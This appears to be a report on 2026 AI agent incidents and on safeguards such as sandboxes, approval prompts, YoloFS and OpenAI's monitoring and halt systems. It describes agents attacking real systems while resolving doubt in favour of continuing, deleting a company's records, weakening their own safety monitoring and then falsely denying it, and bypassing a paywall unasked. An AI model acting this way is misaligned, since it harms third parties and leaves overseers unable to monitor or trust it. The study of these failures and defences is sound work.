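In July Anthropic said these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. This was a natural reading, since the prompts had falsely told the agents that they had no internet access, and Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

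By September, several experiments had changed Anthropic's mind. It conceded that it should not have inferred the model's beliefs from the model's own statements about them.

Researchers showed copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the PyPI incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but it rarely did so while pursuing its plan.

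The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. But it acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time with or without those signs, which suggests that a mistaken belief about the internet was not the main cause.

The belief did matter when a line in a tool result stated outright that the system was on the public internet and was not a replica. In that condition, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the upload by its original route, and in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. The model therefore did take into account whether its targets were real, but it resolved any doubt in favor of going ahead.

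The UK test provides similar evidence. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that did not support its answer. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it results from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they do not know enough about the training to confirm this.

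Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, but the model's answers were inconsistent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was continuing given that estimate, it lowered the figure to 1–2% and carried on.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model appeared to act on a false belief, since it stopped as soon as it dropped that belief, but in most replays it continued attacking. Mistaken beliefs therefore contributed to these incidents, but would not have caused them without a tendency to keep going when the evidence was doubtful.

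### OpenAI's disclosures and the delays in reporting

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

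By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The consequences of the OpenAI cases now public vary greatly. Hugging Face lost private data and had to rebuild machines, whereas few people used the old German-language wiki that was taken over.

On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks this could be a "benign" excess of persistence but admits it has no satisfying explanation. Even if it was benign, the consequences could be serious, because weaker monitoring makes it harder to notice what the agents do next.

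Anthropic has also been slow to discover some incidents. It found the January break-in by Opus 4.6 only in August. In another test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Such delays prevent the people affected from changing passwords, checking records or discarding false information while it would still help.

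### What the agents believed and whom they harmed

All four cases below arose in hacking tests with the usual filters off.

| Case | What the agent took its target to be | What it was supposed to attack | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in the UK test | A simulated maintainer | AISI's simulated network | Developers who had to deal with the malicious code; no lasting harm found |
| Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | Part of a simulated internet | A fictional company | A security company whose database the agent entered, and the owners of the other machines |
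| Opus 4.7 and the real company | A real company that was part of the exercise | A fictional company with the same name | The company, which had data copied and records deleted |
| Anthropic's research model | Part of a replica of the internet, until it realised its mistake | A fictional target | The owners of the accounts it broke into |

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible for methods such as malware, which an agent tidying files has little reason to write. It is less convincing for the tendency to treat a limit as an obstacle, which also appears in ordinary work. OpenAI's two monitoring cases began with routine instructions. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, describes an internal statistics project at Anthropic in which Claude got past a paywall, without being asked to, to collect vote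 counts from the state of Georgia. Anthropic says Claude did not access individual voters' records.

The PocketOS deletion also happened during ordinary work. It required no hacking skill, and it harmed a real company more than the UK test harmed anyone.

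## Limiting what an agent can do and undoing what it did

The gains from better training may not hold up outside tests, so anyone who runs an agent also needs safeguards that work when the model makes a bad decision. The six main ones are narrow and short-lived credentials, separate test systems, isolated workspaces, confirmation before irreversible actions, monitoring with a way to stop the agent, and backups that the agent can't reach. System administrators used most of these long before agents existed. They can help whatever caused the bad decision, unlike a filter for planted text, which addresses only one cause.

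### One deletion request and six safeguards

Suppose Dana's agent has been tidying the Projects folder for several hours. Compaction has dropped her instruction to leave the Hadley subfolder alone, and the agent wrongly concludes that the 340 files in it are old copies and proposes deleting them. The table shows what each safeguard would do if the ones above it were missing or had failed.

| Safeguard | What happens to the request | Result |
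|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | The storage service refuses it, because the token allows moving files but not erasing them | Nothing lost |
| Separate test system | The agent is working on a duplicate of the firm's storage, and its token doesn't work on the real one | Nothing lost |
| Isolated workspace | The sandbox holds only the subfolders Dana selected, and Hadley is not among them | Nothing lost, unless she included all of Projects |
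| Confirmation | Dana sees that the agent wants to delete 340 files in Hadley, and refuses | Nothing lost, if she reads the message |
| Monitoring and stopping | A program notices the burst of deletions and halts the agent after 60 files | 60 files lost |
| Backup out of reach | The firm restores last night's copy | Today's edits lost |

Monitoring and backups only reduce the loss. The other four measures can prevent it, but three of them depend on someone setting the right limits beforehand, and the fourth, confirmation, depends on Dana paying attention when the request arrives.

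A short-lived credential would not have helped here, because the agent asked during the job, but it helps prevent misuse afterwards. In the original example, both of Dana's tokens still worked after the agent had finished, so anyone who obtained them could have used them months later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, lists a reduction in "standing privileges" among the changes the company made after the Hugging Face intrusion. Standing privileges are permissions that stay in place whether or not any current task needs them.

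The best experimental support for separate test systems comes from the reconstruction of the Replit case, in which models wiped the live data only in runs where the software tests shared the live database. Test and live systems also need separate credentials. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it found a token that also worked on the live system.

Sandboxes, or isolated workspaces, are common in coding tools, but many users don't have one switched on. Zhong and colleagues compared six popular harnesses and found that two used a sandbox by default, three left it to the user to turn on, and one had none. A sandbox can also be too strict or too loose. In 41 of their 290 reports of file misuse, it blocked legitimate tasks, such as building a program or running its tests, or left valuable files exposed inside its limits. When a sandboxed command fails, harnesses often ask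 the user whether to run it without the sandbox, and after enough of these requests some users turn the sandbox off.

A backup is out of an agent's reach only if no credential the agent could obtain can delete it, which was not true of the backups PocketOS could see. Restoring a backup can recover a deleted contract, but it can't undo the disclosure of a password to a stranger.

### Why people stop reading approval prompts

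Approval prompts become less effective as users learn that nearly every request is harmless and stop reading them. If one request in 500 would do damage, a user who approves everything makes the right decision 99.8% of the time. Reading each request carefully takes time every day and changes the outcome perhaps once in several weeks. Approving without reading is therefore quite reasonable for any single request, but a user who always does it will also approve the harmful ones.

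The volume of work also makes it harder to read each approval request carefully. One of OpenAI's heaviest internal users, with 60 hours of agent work in a day, would get 600 requests if each agent asked ten times an hour, a hypothetical but modest rate. That is more than one a minute over an eight-hour day. Many people avoid this by letting the agent act without asking.

Developers have tried several ways to ask users for approval less often. Most coding harnesses come with rules that allow some commands and block others or require approval for them. Five of the six that Zhong and colleagues examined had between 10 and about 150 such rules by default. But the rules match the text of a command, and the same text can have very different effects depending on which files are present. In 52 of the 290 reports, a filter of this kind misjudged a command.

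A second approach is to have another model review actions first. OpenAI now generally requires staff who use Codex to turn on Auto-Review, a feature that judges whether an action looks risky and refers doubtful ones to the user, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Anthropic's auto mode works similarly. People then get few enough requests to read them, but if the reviewing model wrongly approves an action, no person sees it.

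Someone who carefully reviews each action can still miss harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI has concluded that controls on individual actions are no longer enough for models that run for hours, days or weeks, and that reviewers have to look at the whole run. If Dana's agent merged two documents a day, she might sensibly approve every merge and find after three months that her project archive was gone.

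### What an approved command leaves out

Even a user who reads a prompt may not learn what the command will do. If an agent asks to run a project's clean-up script, the prompt shows only the script's name. The files it will delete depend on the instructions inside the script and on what the folder contains at that moment. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a command to build a program, which looks routine even if a library that the program uses has been altered to change the user's settings. The agent may not know what a command does either. In one of their reports, an agent erased a file and then wrote that no problems had occurred.

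The gap also matters in deciding who is responsible for a loss. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) starts from the weak position of customers today. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit the companies' liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, and a customer with a claim may need logs that the company holds.

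One proposal is for the company selling an agent to make specific promises, such as "no destructive actions without permission", and deposit money to back them. The harness records every tool call and approval. After each entry, it sends the customer a signed fingerprint of the record, so the customer can detect later changes. When a customer reports a broken promise, an independent verifier checks the record, and the customer receives a fixed payment if the claim is right. The company also loses if it fails to produce the record within three days.

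Each approval in this system covers one exact call with its exact inputs. That works well for an email, whose inputs include the recipient and the text, but the only input for a shell command is the line the agent typed. The record could prove that Dana approved a clean-up script, but not that she had agreed to lose the Hadley files, because their names were never in the request. Hua and colleagues acknowledge their system can check only what the records expose.

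The system's ability to detect violations depended heavily on the records. Across three sets of test tasks, it found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. When the harness recorded permissions and security-relevant details as structured data, not just as conversation, the figure rose to 79.8%. The false-positive rate was about 7% in both versions, which seems high for a system that pays out automatically. The insurance also depends on the customer noticing the harm, so it would do little about an undetected theft of credentials. A payment also doesn't restore lost data, such as two and a half years of students' homework.

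### A file system that shows and reverses changes

Zhong and colleagues think the storage itself should supply the missing information. They built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the user's real files, and connected it to the coding agents Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini.

First, YoloFS stores the agent's file writes and deletions separately and leaves the original files unchanged until the user accepts the changes. Meanwhile, the agent sees the files as though the changes had been made, so it can keep working.

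It also takes a snapshot after each command and can list the files that command altered. If the list shows that a command meant to change two files has removed 340, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.

Lastly, YoloFS controls which files the agent may open, because a snapshot can't undo the reading of a secret. Users can decide about sensitive files when the agent first tries to access them, instead of writing a complete set of rules before starting. YoloFS then applies those decisions for the rest of the work.

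With YoloFS, the agent might have noticed the size of its deletion of the Hadley files and reversed it. If not, Dana would have found 340 deletions listed for her review at the end of the job, with the originals still in place.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agents detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent kept the changes because they looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user. YoloFS slowed file operations only negligibly.

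The results on routine tasks are more persuasive. They suggest that a safeguard can reduce interruptions without making the agent less useful, whereas most of the other safeguards improve one at the expense of the other. The evidence on self-correction is weaker because eight successes in 11 tasks are compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 94%. The researchers also designed the tasks themselves and developed the remedy after studying the failures it was meant to fix, so a test by another team would be stronger evidence.

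Even if the results hold up, YoloFS has two limits. First, it covers only local files, so it would not have saved the PocketOS database, which the agent deleted through a web call to another company. Railway's new 48-hour delay makes deletions reversible on that kind of system, but an email or a payment can't be reversed this way once sent. Second, the final review depends on a person, who might approve a long list of changes as carelessly as a series of prompts. One list of actual effects is still easier to check than several hundred commands whose effects the user has to guess.

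### OpenAI's restrictions after its incidents

OpenAI has gone further than most operators would need to, because it trains models that are good at breaking out of restricted environments. Right after the Hugging Face intrusion, it suspended research jobs that let frontier models run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then allowed them to resume one by one under stricter isolation. In August it announced that it had also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI admits "great cost and delays" to its research.

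The August announcement also describes how OpenAI monitors its models. Small detectors examine a model's internal activity with every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower AI systems that investigate more thoroughly. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it calls in three teams, who are expected to pause the job if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

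*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 23 October that the company would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. Isolation had failed in September, when a configuration fault gave a research model limited internet access and the model sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent places.

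In September, the slow part was deciding to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, and it is designed to cut off output if Control Room itself breaks down. The 35 seconds don't include the time someone takes to decide, but OpenAI has removed that delay for one kind of alert. Its systems now halt a job automatically if a model in training reaches the internet.

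Halting a job helps most when the harm takes hours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took up to 13 hours to gain wide control of its machines, so alerting someone who then halted them within about an hour would probably have prevented much of the damage. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is too fast for a person to step in. Fast, irreversible actions like that one need safeguards that apply before the action runs.

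OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the model has no internet access, and OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think that training alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and live infrastructure, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, along with filters and monitoring.

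OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation, as a goal not yet reached. These measures are sensible, and several respond directly to failures in July. But OpenAI wrote the rules, its own advisory group applies them, and a committee of its foundation's board supervises the process, so outsiders have to take much of the process on trust.

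### Which tasks can bear wide access

If an agent has to ask before moving each file, the user might as well tidy the folder themselves. An operator who sets the limits too tightly will probably loosen them all after a week of interruptions, and many sandboxes end up switched off this way. It makes more sense to give an agent wide access where mistakes would do little harm and limit it strictly elsewhere.

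Guidance from CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, advises looking at each harmful task separately when testing agents for hijacking. The guidance, last updated in December 2025, does not cover setting permissions, but this advice is just as useful there. An operator can consider the worst that a single call to each tool would do, and withhold the tool if that is unacceptable, even if the model rarely makes such a call.

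The evidence supports giving agents wide access when they work on copies that somebody can restore. Coding in a sandbox is the clearest case, provided that the project's history is saved elsewhere and the sandbox contains no live credentials. An agent there can rewrite or delete any file, and the worst result is usually a few hours of lost work. However, some of the partial losses that Zhong and colleagues recorded involved work that users had not yet saved to the project's history, so users should save their work there before the agent starts. Analysing public documents or running simulations is similarly low-risk.

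Read-only access is safer than permission to delete, but only for material that isn't confidential. An agent that can read a payroll file and send data outside the organization can leak the file without changing anything.

Strict limits are most justified for payments, messages to outsiders, changes to live databases and anything involving credentials, because one wrong call can do lasting harm that stopping the agent or restoring a backup may not repair. Many jobs mix these actions with work that is easier to undo, and an operator can often separate the two. Dana's agent could freely rename and move files in a copy of Projects, place suspected duplicates in a holding folder, and write its summary as a draft. Dana would then check the list of changes and one email at the end of the day.
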